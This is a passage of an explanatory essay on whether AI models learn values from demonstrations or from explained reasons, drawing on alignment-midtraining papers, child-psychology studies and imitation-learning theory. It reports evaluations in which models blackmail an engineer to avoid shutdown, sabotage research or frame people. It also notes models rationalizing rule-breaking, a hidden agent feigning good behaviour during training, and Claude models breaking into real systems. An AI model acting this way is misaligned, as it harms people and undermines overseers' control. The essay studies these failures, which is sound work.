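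This has no counterpart in children. A teacher who loves cats can pass that on by smiling at one, but other observers could see the smile too. Children don't become fond of cats by copying out telephone numbers that a cat lover wrote down. Human learners also don't begin as exact copies of their teachers. Even identical twins have different brains because they have had different experiences, and a lesson doesn't adjust a child's brain connection by connection until it produces the teacher's exact output. Byrnes's account of human imitation, in which people copy because they want to, would also rule out this kind of transfer, because the student sees no sign of anything to want.

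The persona account also doesn't easily explain subliminal learning. Nothing about "845, 778, 982" suggests that its writer loves cats. The account works when pretraining has linked a response with a kind of person, as it has linked sabotage with malice, but the link between these numbers and loving cats seems to be peculiar to one model's parameters.

The subliminal learning experiments measure something weaker than the transfer of a value without the teacher's manner. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that if a teacher loves owls and the student then names owls, the student may have acquired the preference or only the concept of an owl. The student also gives up nothing by naming a favourite animal. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students sometimes pick up related traits as well as, or instead of, the teacher's own. Developers still face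 a risk, because reading through a teacher's outputs and deleting the bad ones may not remove everything the student can learn from them.

### Who is playing the character?

Even if demonstrations give the Assistant good values, the underlying model may have aims of its own. Marks and colleagues set out a range of views on this. At one extreme, the model has alien aims and plays the Assistant only to further them. They compare it to an actor playing Hamlet, who could have Hamlet call for higher pay for actors. At the other extreme, the model is like a computer running a simulation. The Assistant inside it may have goals, but the simulation itself has none, just as the laws of physics have no goals.

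Intermediate cases are also possible. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate a character who knows and lies, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case the user is still deceived, but examining the Assistant's honesty would not reveal the problem because no character is lying.

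Demonstrations can't show which view is right, because an actor and a simulation would both produce the demonstrated response. Marks and colleagues therefore look at text outside the Assistant's turns. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual conversation format, it continued them as part of a computer file, much as a base model would. A hidden agent with steady aims would have no obvious reason to do that.

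In another test, however, fine-tuning had evidently affected more than the Assistant's own lines. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which the user was tossing a coin to choose between a probability problem (heads) and planning how to poison a city's water supply (tails). Asked to continue the user's message, Claude wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the base model usually chose the two about equally often. Claude might have preferences of its own that match the Assistant's, or the Assistant's traits might carry over into whatever else the model simulates. Marks and colleagues don't think the evidence is enough to decide between these explanations.

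### Is accurate imitation safe either way?

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that a model that imitates people well doesn't need to share their values to avoid causing human extinction. No one has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would let everyone die if they had. A model that did both would be a very poor imitation of a person, and training for accurate imitation discourages that kind of error.

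The obvious objection is that a hidden agent could imitate people perfectly during training and pursue its own aims afterwards. Cohen and Hutter give two replies. First, such an agent would need to believe that its outputs affect a world that continues after training, and predicting human behaviour does not require that belief. Second, the agent's only useful role during training would be to approve the output of whatever part of the network does the imitating, which takes no ability. Each update would therefore tend to repurpose the agent's parameters for something more useful, gradually removing the agent. They admit that this second reply depends on how the network is built and is not conclusive.

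The argument is persuasive about a model trained only to imitate people, but it supports a weaker conclusion than it may seem to. A model that perfectly imitates someone who plants security holes will plant them too. A model could also run as a million copies at once, which no person has ever done, so it could have effects that no person has had even if it behaved like a person in every conversation.

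The more important reply is that today's assistants are no longer pure imitators. Cohen and Hutter exclude reinforcement learning (RL) agents, which they regard as a serious danger because developers train them to be as competent as possible instead of as human as possible. Assistants usually go through RL after SFT, which is also why Byrnes expects imitation to offer less protection in future. Even a model trained only with SFT may be copying a teacher trained with RL. Accurate imitation then reproduces the teacher's dispositions, including any that a person would not have.

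Developers' later training, called post-training, makes models less like people by at least one measure. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how well models predicted 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. In almost every comparison, the base model did better than its post-trained version. The average difference was small, about 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models, but it has grown from 0.02 in the Qwen2 family to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

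This supports the reply to Cohen and Hutter, but most of it doesn't count against the persona account. A model that has settled on one knowledgeable, careful character should be worse at predicting what thousands of ordinary people will do, including their mistakes. The largest losses were on language and reasoning tasks, where the Assistant's answers are likely to differ most from a typical participant's. Fine-tuning can also improve these predictions. Centaur, a model trained on responses from an earlier version of the collection, predicted people better even on tasks new to it.

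One of their results is harder to reconcile with the idea that a model can simulate anyone. When the researchers told models a participant's age, gender, nationality and other details, the models' predictions of that participant's responses hardly changed, even in experiments on development, where age is known to matter. Such details may not be enough to identify a person. But if a model can't accurately simulate an individual from a description, the character it infers from demonstrations may also be cruder than the person or persona the developers had in mind.

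## Does explaining the reasons add what showing leaves out?

A model that infers a character from demonstrations can infer the wrong one, because the same examples usually fit several. Suppose an assistant tells many users that it prefers cream cheese to Brie. It may value affordable things or American things, or it may just have tastes in cheese. More examples of the same kind can't show which explanation is right, as with the robot that always saw the cup beside the bowl.

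Developers could add examples where the two values lead to different choices, such as a choice between a cheap French cheese and an expensive American one. But they can't foresee every pair of values that their examples fail to distinguish. They could also explain the choices, as parents often do, which could lead the learner to favour one value before seeing any examples.

### The cheese experiment

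Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tried this on language models. A model spec, like a constitution, describes how developers want a model to behave. Midtraining is an extra training stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. The researchers wrote two specs with the same cheese preferences, but one justified them by affordability and the other by American culture. They generated a varied collection of documents discussing each spec and trained one copy of a small Llama base model on each collection. Then they fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

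The two models differed on subjects the conversations never mentioned. One preferred more affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly.

There is a duller explanation for part of this. Documents that praise American culture might make a model more pro-American whatever it later learns about cheese. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and tested for this by calculating

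T(documents and cheese) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

where T is how strongly a model shows the value. Suppose a model gives pro-American answers 40% of the time with neither kind of training, 45% with cheese only and 60% with documents only. If the two effects simply add up, training on both gives 65%, and the formula gives zero. If training on both gives 80%, the formula gives 15 percentage points, and the documents have changed what the cheese examples taught.

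Baines and colleagues tested six models on two values, which gave twelve such results. Six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. The Llama model showed the effect for American values but not for affordability. Three of the models were more pro-American after training on the documents alone than after training on both the documents and the cheese examples. The researchers called the effects "small and inconsistent", though they trained each model only once and had to rebuild some of the data and scoring. An explanation can therefore determine what a model learns from ambiguous examples, but not reliably.

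### Refusing with and without reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied explanations in a more serious setting. Anthropic tests its Claude models as agents in fictional companies, where they could act unethically to achieve their goals. In one test, the agent learns that the man about to shut it down is having an affair, and could blackmail him. In two others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Across the three tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

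The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas in which the assistant always resisted the temptation. This reduced misconduct only to 15%. They then generated new responses using instructions that, for example, described the assistant as deeply opposed to deception, and removed those instructions before training. In the new responses, the assistant still resisted every time, but it more often discussed its ethics and values instead of passing over the opportunity without comment. Training on these responses reduced misconduct to about 3%.

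| Fine-tuning data | Approximate size | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Correct behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Correct behaviour with more ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More data of the same kind | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users facing a dilemma | 3 million tokens | 1% |

The reasoning was part of the response that a user would see, because the researchers had switched off Claude's separate reasoning traces. A bare refusal might teach less. An agent that leaves a rival's records alone may care about honesty, may fear getting caught or may not have noticed that it could alter them, and the demonstrated tokens could be the same in all three cases. If the response also gives a reason, fewer kinds of agent would have written it.

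The advice conversations in the last row resemble the tests less, because the user has the dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or escaping oversight. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, suggests faster approval for reversible measures and says that the decision belongs with the grid's operators, its leadership and perhaps its regulators. Nobody in the conversation offers Claude anything or threatens to replace it. Yet training on such advice reduced blackmail and sabotage as much as training on a dataset 28 times the size in which the agent itself faced temptations.

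The persona selection model would predict this, since someone who gives scrupulous advice is less likely to blackmail people. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader assessment of misconduct. By contrast, Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas resembling the tests. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

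### What the rewriting changed

To make the advice data, Claude wrote a user's message, revised it, and answered it under an instruction to follow the constitution. A fresh copy of Claude then rewrote the answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped revising the user's message, misconduct rose from about 1% to 2%, a difference within the margin of error. When they skipped rewriting the answer, misconduct rose to 19%, almost as high as before any training.

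The researchers conclude that reasons matter more than actions, but their comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the reasons. A copy of Claude that rewrites an answer to fit the constitution can improve the recommendation as well as the justification. The instructions in the earlier comparison also called for a more scrupulous character, who might notice different problems and propose different remedies. Even the plainer transcripts contained some ethical reasoning. In one that the researchers reproduce, the assistant refuses to sabotage a rival system because doing so "would compromise my integrity".

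A cleaner experiment would keep the action and tone of each response fixed and replace its reasons with irrelevant ones. Bhambri and colleagues ran a similar experiment on reasoning traces and found that useless traces sometimes worked nearly as well as valid ones. Until somebody does the same with ethical reasons, the safer conclusion is that richer and more careful demonstrations taught the model more than bare refusals did.

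### Documents and stories

Anthropic also trained models on explanations that were not demonstrations. Before fine-tuning, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents discussing Claude's constitution, such as invented blog posts and podcast transcripts, and on fiction about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents lowered misconduct rates by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

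Many of the stories described ordinary but difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. A narrator can describe how a character reaches a decision, which a chat transcript may leave out. Stories may also correct expectations the model formed in pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated the tests as the opening of a drama and behaved as AIs in science fiction often do. In the sabotage test, Claude misbehaved more when the prompt gave the AI a different name.

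The researchers warn that a model may memorise a constitution without internalising it, so that it recites the document perfectly but ignores it when acting. As evidence against this, they found that models that recalled the constitution better also answered open questions more in line with it and blackmailed less. But those models had trained on different amounts and mixtures of documents, so better data could have improved recall and behaviour separately. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

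Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes the same problem in Gemini 3 Flash. Early versions trained on documents could list the desired traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. The effects of fine-tuning on chat demonstrations carried over to new settings, including conversations in which another AI pressed the model to confirm a delusion. Adding the documents often helped further, though not on every test.

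Li and colleagues found a larger benefit from combining explanations with demonstrations. Their spec for agents drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to explain why fear of termination can distort judgement. The fine-tuning examples were simple, single question-and-answer exchanges, but in the tests the model acted as a company's email agent and encountered information that it might be replaced.

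| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning with reasoning traces | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then the same fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

In one case, the advantage of the documents shrank as the researchers increased the number of fine-tuning demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. At the upper end, the Qwen3 model fine-tuned with reasoning traces but no documents caught up with the version that had both, and the two had misconduct rates near zero. The test may have become too easy to separate them, or enough demonstrations with reasons may eventually teach what the documents teach. With the documents, this model needed only about a tenth as many demonstrations to do equally well, so the documents' main benefit may be efficiency.

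OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that documents had much less effect. The researchers trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, and another copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave badly. Both copies then went through training in mathematics, coding and reasoning. They still differed on multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents. But they scored about the same on most chat tests, and neither differed overall on agentic tests from a copy trained without such documents.

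This doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's results. OpenAI's documents described fictional AIs rather than the model's own constitution. The team also deliberately left out safety training, so the model saw no demonstrations of good conduct that the documents could explain. When Kutasov and colleagues followed their documents with RL that rewarded harmless behaviour, the benefit lasted.

### Adults who preach generosity

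Psychologists have separated the effects of a demonstrator's words and actions more cleanly than AI researchers have. In experiments that James Bryan and Nancy Walbek published in 1970, children watched someone play a game and win prizes, some of which the winner could give to charity. The demonstrator either gave or kept the winnings, and urged generosity, urged greed or talked about something neutral. When the children played, their donations followed what the demonstrator had done, with little effect from what the demonstrator had said.

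J. Philippe Rushton ran a related study in 1975 with 140 children aged seven to eleven, according to Florida Tech's *Children & Generosity*. Seeing a generous example increased the children's giving immediately and weeks later, while preaching about generosity was less effective. Examples also influence children outside Britain and America. In India, Blake (2016) found that an adult's influence on children's giving grew with age.

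Children do learn something from preaching. The textbook author David Myers summarises the research as showing that children who see a hypocrite tend to copy both the words and the actions. Bandura and McDonald found that hearing an adult's moral verdicts can change the ones children give. A child can therefore learn to talk generously while keeping the prizes.

In 2009, Joseph Henrich gave a reason why actions should carry more weight than words. Anybody can claim to believe something, so a learner benefits from looking for actions that the speaker would have reason to avoid if they didn't believe it. If someone tells you a mushroom is safe and then eats it, you have better grounds for eating one yourself. Henrich called such actions credibility-enhancing displays.

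Some invented numbers show how this could work for generosity. Suppose a child thinks there is a 50% chance that an adult values giving. Adults who value giving preach it 90% of the time, and other adults preach it 60% of the time. After hearing the adult preach, the child should be 60% sure that the adult values giving. Now suppose that adults who value giving donate 80% of the time and other adults donate 10% of the time. The child's confidence should rise to 92% if the adult donates and fall to 25% if the adult keeps everything. An adult who preaches giving but keeps everything therefore sets a bad example and also gives the child a reason to disbelieve the preaching.

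Sermons also differ in content. *Content of preachings and power of the model/preacher* reports experiments in which children could donate part of their earnings anonymously. Appeals to empathy increased donations regardless of who made them. This result is a better case for explanation, because an appeal to empathy, unlike a bare instruction to be generous, explains what is good about giving.

The psychologist Martin Hoffman thought that parents' explanations work in the same way. He distinguished three kinds of discipline: asserting power, withdrawing affection, and induction, his term for pointing out how the child's behaviour affects someone else. In 1967, he and Herbert Saltzstein reported that seventh-graders whose mothers often used induction tended to feel more guilt about wrongdoing and show more consideration for others, while those whose mothers often asserted power tended to show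 less of both. They found this pattern mainly in middle-class families, and it was only a correlation. Considerate children may be easier to reason with, which could be why their mothers used induction more.

Joan Grusec and Jacqueline Goodnow argued in 1994 that reasoning with a child doesn't always work better than other discipline. In their account, a child internalises a value by first understanding the parent's message correctly and then accepting it. A clear explanation helps with understanding, but acceptance depends more on whether the child thinks the demand is fair, wants to go along with the parent and feels that the value is their own.

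Explanatory documents help a model with something like the first step, since they indicate which value the demonstrations express. SFT has no counterpart to acceptance, or to motivation in Bandura's theory. But a model can still learn about a value without acting on it, as the early versions of Gemini did. A reader commenting on *Model Spec Midtraining* worried about a more troubling version, in which a model that already understood its situation might conclude that its developers wanted a certain display and decide to "play along for now". The researchers replied that they normally train on the documents before the model has learned to be an assistant. Their tests on email agents, however, used models that were already assistants.

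### Have the models only learned to preach?

A model might learn the assistant's stated reasons only as a more elaborate style to copy. It could learn to write a paragraph about ethics before it acts, much as reasoning models learn to write "wait". Writing that paragraph could improve its conduct without changing what it values, because a model that has just written that blackmail is manipulative and wrong is unlikely to go on to write a threat. But it could still behave badly when it wrote a different paragraph or none.

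Khursheed and colleagues found some support for this reading. They wrote three versions of their constitution with the same rules. One gave no reasons, one said that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and one derived the other rules from loyalty to America. When asked to explain their preferences, the trained models gave the kind of reason they had been taught. But the reasons had little effect on how well the models behaved, either before or after RL that rewarded breaking the rules. Models trained on each version learned to argue that a rule didn't cover the request.

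Li and colleagues had found that explanations reduced this kind of argument. After training on bare rules, one Qwen model misapplied its rules to justify harm in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules lowered this to 12%, and adding explanations of the values behind the rules lowered it to 2%. But Khursheed and colleagues went on to reward their model for breaking the rules, which Li and colleagues didn't do. Loyalty to America is also an odd reason not to help someone make a weapon, and a better reason might have lasted longer.

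A model that has learned to give reasons for good conduct can still rationalize misconduct, and this problem isn't confined to small experimental models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names motivated reasoning as one of the failings behind incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests.

The closest parallel to the greedy preacher comes from Baines and colleagues. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. They trained some models on documents about clerks who follow a charter that sets out fair rules for sharing the work and never mentions cost, and others on documents about clerks who choose the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned every model on 8,192 assignments in which both motives led to the same choice of crew, and tested it on assignments in which they led to different choices.

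| Documents | Choice measured | All examples fit both motives | 2% of examples favour the other motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks who follow the charter | Crew required by the charter | 90% | 13% |
| Clerks who maximise profit | Cheapest crew | 92% | 46% |

For the last column, the researchers had replaced just 164 of the examples, yet these demonstrations outweighed 190 million tokens of documents. When questioned in conversation, the first model still endorsed the charter about as readily as before, but it did not act accordingly.

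A sensible learner might have changed its behaviour too. Suppose a clerk who follows the charter would choose the cheap crew by mistake in 1% of such cases, while a clerk who cares about profit would choose it in 99%. Each contrary example then multiplies the odds in favour of profit by 99, so three of them almost cancel odds of a million to one in favour of the charter. The other 98% of the examples fit both motives, so they don't raise the odds in favour of the charter. The calculation doesn't explain why the model went on endorsing the charter, because a learner that had inferred a single consistent character would have changed its stated opinion along with its choices.

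Reinforcement learning produced a similar split. Baines and colleagues took models trained on the charter documents and rewarded them for choosing crews that fitted both motives, instead of showing them assignments. The models that wrote out their reasoning often considered the charter, sometimes in phrases that appeared only in the documents, and then chose the cheaper crew.

### Results that preaching alone doesn't explain

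Kutasov and colleagues found that after training on the advice conversations, the assistant mostly stopped blackmailing the engineer, even though that setting had different tasks, tools and stakes. This suggests that the models learned more than how to talk about ethics. Children who learned from a hypocrite, by contrast, did not act on what they had learned to say. The comparison isn't exact, because nothing Claude did in the advice data contradicted what it said.

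The trading clerks also followed the charter without first explaining their reasons. Their demonstrations contained little more than the name of the chosen crew. As long as no example contradicted the charter, the models kept choosing the crew it required, even as that crew became more expensive. They passed only a modest version of the test of cost, since the money was fictional and not their own. After training on the 164 contrary examples, the models broke the charter more often as the required crew became more expensive.

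Google DeepMind came closest to separating manner from conduct. Many of its demonstrations began by acknowledging the user's feelings, and the team suspected that this habit led the model to agree with delusions. When they removed those examples and retrained the model, responses with such openings fell from 26% to 20%. The model remained about as good at not confirming delusions as it had been with the full data, so its better conduct evidently didn't depend much on that habit. The same project also showed how easily a habit can spread. In an early attempt to teach the model when to ask for clarification, each example was reasonable by itself, but the model learned to ask for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?".

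Explanation seems to work best alongside examples of the behaviour it explains. Baines and colleagues also trained models on demonstrations that covered only five of the charter's seven clauses. For the other two, the documents raised the rate of correct choices from 19% to 53% in their largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The benefit shrank when the documents described those two clauses without worked examples. A model can apparently extend a demonstrated character to rules it has only read about, but not reliably.

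Explanations may not be necessary for broad improvement, either. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for showing beneficial traits in realistic situations. Its behaviour improved in areas outside the training, and the improvement held up when users tried to undermine it. The model learned through practice, with feedback on its own responses.

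Good results on such tests also do not establish how safe the finished models are. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report. The absence of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence that explanations have given Claude good values. Kutasov and colleagues write that models are not yet capable enough for failures such as blackmail to pose catastrophic risks, so a model with worse values would probably not have caused a catastrophe.

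## How far does training resemble an apprenticeship?

In an apprenticeship, the master explains the work, does it where the novice can watch, corrects the novice's attempts and hands over more of the job as the novice improves. *Cognitive Apprenticeship*, by Collins, Brown and Newman, describes this as the most common way to learn skilled work, from painting to medicine and law, before schools became widespread. SFT corresponds to watching the master, and other kinds of training supply some of the other parts, but not all of them.

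### How apprentices pick up standards

Collins and colleagues wanted to teach reading, writing and mathematics through apprenticeship, and Learning Theories' *Cognitive Apprenticeship (Collins et al.)* lists the six methods they proposed. In modelling, an expert shows how to do a task. In coaching, the expert watches the novice try it and comments. In scaffolding, the expert helps with the parts the novice can't yet manage and gradually withdraws that help. In articulation, novices put their reasoning into words, and in reflection, they compare their work with an expert's. In exploration, they choose problems of their own.

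In their 1991 book *Situated Learning*, the anthropologist Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger focus on what an apprentice becomes. They describe newcomers who start with small jobs that the trade needs and move towards its central work, a process they call legitimate peripheral participation. An extract in New Learning Online's *Lave and Wenger on Situated Learning* contrasts this with "receiving" a body of facts. Newcomers absorb a community's ways of acting as they become members of it.

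Lave studied apprenticeship among Vai and Gola tailors in Liberia. A new apprentice starts with the last steps in making a pair of trousers, sewing on buttons and hemming cuffs, then learns to sew the pieces together and finally to cut them out. This order limits the damage from early mistakes, since a badly sewn button is easy to redo but a bad cut can ruin the cloth. Apprentices also handle finished trousers from the beginning, so they learn what a good pair looks like long before they can make one.

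A tailor who spends time redoing a crooked seam that no customer would notice has learned something close to a value. But Lave observed a working trade and had no comparison group of novices who only watched, so her account can't show which part of the apprenticeship taught the standards.

Being present in the workplace isn't enough for an apprentice to learn the trade. *Stories from "Situated Learning"* retells the book's accounts of four successful apprenticeships and one that failed, among meat cutters. In some supermarkets, apprentices worked at a wrapping machine where they couldn't watch the experienced cutters.

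The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that apprentices need to watch a master because people know more than they can tell. Cyclists steer into a fall to stay upright, but few could state the rule they follow. Polanyi thought an apprentice could pick up rules that even the master didn't know. A model can pick up such rules through SFT too, because a response can contain patterns the demonstrator never noticed. But the skill has to leave some trace in the text, which a tailor's feel for thread tension doesn't.

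### Mistakes the master never makes

Good tailors rarely cut a sleeve too short, so an apprentice who only watches them may never learn how to fix one. A model trained by SFT has the same weakness when it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this can matter. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the learner disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the situations that the expert gets into. Then

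expected cost of learner ≤ expected cost of expert + T²ε

The square appears because the learner can make a mistake at any of T steps, and one mistake can cause errors on up to T steps by putting the learner in situations that no demonstration covered.

The cost can grow much more slowly if the expert corrects the learner's own attempts. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a method for this, called DAgger, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The learner first trains on ordinary demonstrations. It then performs the task itself, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The learner retrains on all the data collected so far and repeats the cycle. The extra cost is at most about uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards.

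The table uses an error rate of 1% and u = 1. The third column gives the expected number of bad steps for a hypothetical learner that never recovers from its first error.

| Steps | Limit after watching only, T²ε | Learner that never recovers | Limit with correction, uTε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 50 | 25 | 10.9 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 37.2 | 1 |

At 100 steps, the limit for watching only is so loose that the learner could be wrong every time.

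The better limit depends on three assumptions. First, mistakes have to be recoverable. If one bad cut ruins the whole garment, u can be as large as T, and correction doesn't improve the guarantee. Second, the learner must be capable of a 1% error rate in the situations it gets itself into, which may be more varied and harder than the expert's. Third, the expert has to be available for repeated rounds of attempts.

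Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a badly steered kart falls off the track. A learner that only imitated human driving didn't improve with more laps, because the laps were much alike and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, the kart had stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a Super Mario game, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The imitator often got stuck against obstacles because it hadn't learned how to get free. Learners trained on their own attempts eventually learned to do this.

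Ross and colleagues also let the expert control some of Mario's moves at first and halved its share each round, much as a master withdraws help. Mario then travelled slightly further, 3,030 units compared with 2,980. They suggest the expert's moves freed Mario from places where he would otherwise have stayed stuck, which made the data more varied.

### When watching may be enough

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that a learner that only watches the expert can do as well as one whose attempts are corrected. The result covers learners trained with the logarithmic loss, which SFT uses. The learner must be able to represent the expert's behaviour exactly and must use the same parameters at every step, and the expert must always act the same way in the same situation. Under these conditions, the learner's shortfall relative to the expert grows in proportion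 to the number of steps, T, rather than T². Without further assumptions, correcting the learner's attempts can't improve on that.

The older limit assumes a fixed error rate per step. Foster and colleagues instead fix the number of demonstrations and ask how likely the learner is to depart from the expert anywhere in the task. Their limit on this probability doesn't grow with the length of the task, because a longer demonstration also gives the learner more information about the parameters shared across steps. Suppose this probability is 5%. Even if every departure ruined the whole task, the expected number of ruined steps would be at most 1 in a 20-step task and 5 in a 100-step task.

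The racing kart broke at least one of these conditions. It steered by applying a simple linear formula to a tiny image, and such a formula almost certainly couldn't reproduce a human driver's steering. A small language model copying a much larger one may have the same problem. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) studies learners that can't represent the expert and finds that growing errors are avoidable in principle, but there is a limit to how far any efficient algorithm can reduce them. The people and models that write demonstrations also vary their answers. Foster and colleagues show that with such experts, the error can again grow with T² unless further conditions hold.

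### Correcting the student's own work

On-policy distillation is a close machine counterpart of coaching. The student model writes a response, and the teacher model scores every token. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares training methods to ways of learning chess. RL is like playing without a coach and finding out only who won. SFT is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. On-policy distillation is like having a teacher grade each move you make.

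In the version that Thinking Machines used, the penalty for a token is

log p(student) − log p(teacher)

where each p is the probability that the model gives the token after the same preceding text. If the student gave a word a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.05, the penalty is log 10, or about 2.3. If the teacher finds the word more likely than the student did, the penalty is negative and training encourages the word.

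The Qwen team at Alibaba compared on-policy distillation with RL on a mathematics competition. A model trained by ordinary distillation scored 55.0%. RL raised this to 67.6% and took 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in about 1,800 hours. Both methods started from a model that had already learned from demonstrations, so the result supports adding correction to demonstrations but doesn't show that correction can replace them.

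The teacher's scores differ somewhat from a master's judgement because they depend on what the teacher would be likely to write next, even when that continues a mistake. Thinking Machines gives the example of a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the answer is zero because they melt. A small student model treated it as arithmetic. The teacher penalised words that began the wrong lines of reasoning but not the wrong answer, which was predictable from the text before it. A human master would have objected to the answer too.

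Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, warn that even a capable teacher can give misleading guidance once the student has gone wrong. They also describe a problem with methods that score only the word the student chose. A penalty discourages that word without identifying a better one, much as an unhelpful coach might criticize a mistake without showing how to correct it. If the student gives the right word almost no probability, it gets little help in finding it. Some newer methods also supply the teacher's preferred words. *Step-Level On-Policy Distillation* (2026) goes further by having the teacher write longer corrections that start from the student's own work. The method's average success rate on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, was 13.4 points higher than that of ordinary on-policy distillation.

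The match between teacher and student also matters. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, the two need compatible ways of thinking, and the teacher must have abilities that are new to the student, not just a higher score on the same kind of test.

### Showing the working

People who learn a manual trade can see how the work gets done. *Cognitive Apprenticeship*, an article from the American Federation of Teachers, contrasts this with reading and solving problems at school, where most of the process is invisible. Reasoning traces show a model something like that process.

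Lù and Reddy (2026), in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, trained a model to operate websites using a larger model's demonstrations. The teacher, Gemini 3 Pro, carried out tasks such as finding a shop's most recent pending order, and another copy of it judged the results. The researchers fine-tuned a much smaller student on the 2,322 attempts that passed, which raised its success rate on a separate set of test tasks from 31.0% to 41.5%. When they removed the teacher's reasoning and kept only its actions, the student reached 33.6%, about a quarter of the improvement.

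The reasoning may have helped by showing the student why the teacher clicked where it did, or by teaching the student to write its own reasoning before acting, but the comparison doesn't separate these two effects.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly higher than Gemini 3 Pro on the test itself, 53.8% against 51.2%, but it was the worse teacher. In an earlier comparison, a student model trained on its demonstrations scored 27.0%, while the same student trained on Gemini 3 Pro's scored 36.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had succeeded less often on the practice tasks that supplied the demonstrations.

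### Attempts alongside demonstrations

Apprentices alternate between watching and trying. Ma, Wang and Chai (2025), in *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch*, used the same alternation to teach a model language from scratch. The student model attempted some text, a teacher model demonstrated, and the student received a reward based on how well it was doing for its stage of development. Students learned words faster this way, and both the attempts and the demonstrations contributed. Students also tended to learn a word better the more often it appeared in their attempts.

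Deng and colleagues combined the two differently for difficult mathematics. They split each expert solution into steps, gave the student model the steps so far and had it reason privately before attempting the next one. They scored each attempt by the proportion of text it shared with the expert's step. If the expert's step has 40 characters, the student's has 60, and 30 of them match, the score is 2 × 30 / (40 + 60) = 0.6. They didn't score the private reasoning, much as a master might inspect an apprentice's seam without judging how the apprentice thought about it.

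| Training | Average score on competition mathematics |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 24.6% |
| SFT on full reasoning traces | 16.6% |
| RL on final answers | 24.5% |
| Scored attempts at each step | 27.6% |

The student learned more when it could reach the expert's step in its own way than when it had to copy the whole trace. But every attempt began from the expert's correct earlier steps, so the student got no practice in recovering from earlier mistakes.

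Wei and Kim (2026), in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, studied recovery from wrong turns in a simple mathematical model. A learner must find a target at the end of one of W branches. Each branch has K stages, with L parallel links across each stage. In SFT, the learner sees only the shortest routes. When the learner enters a wrong branch and turns round, it reaches junctions where L of the L + 1 exits lead back towards the dead end. It has never seen these junctions from that direction, so it chooses an exit at random.

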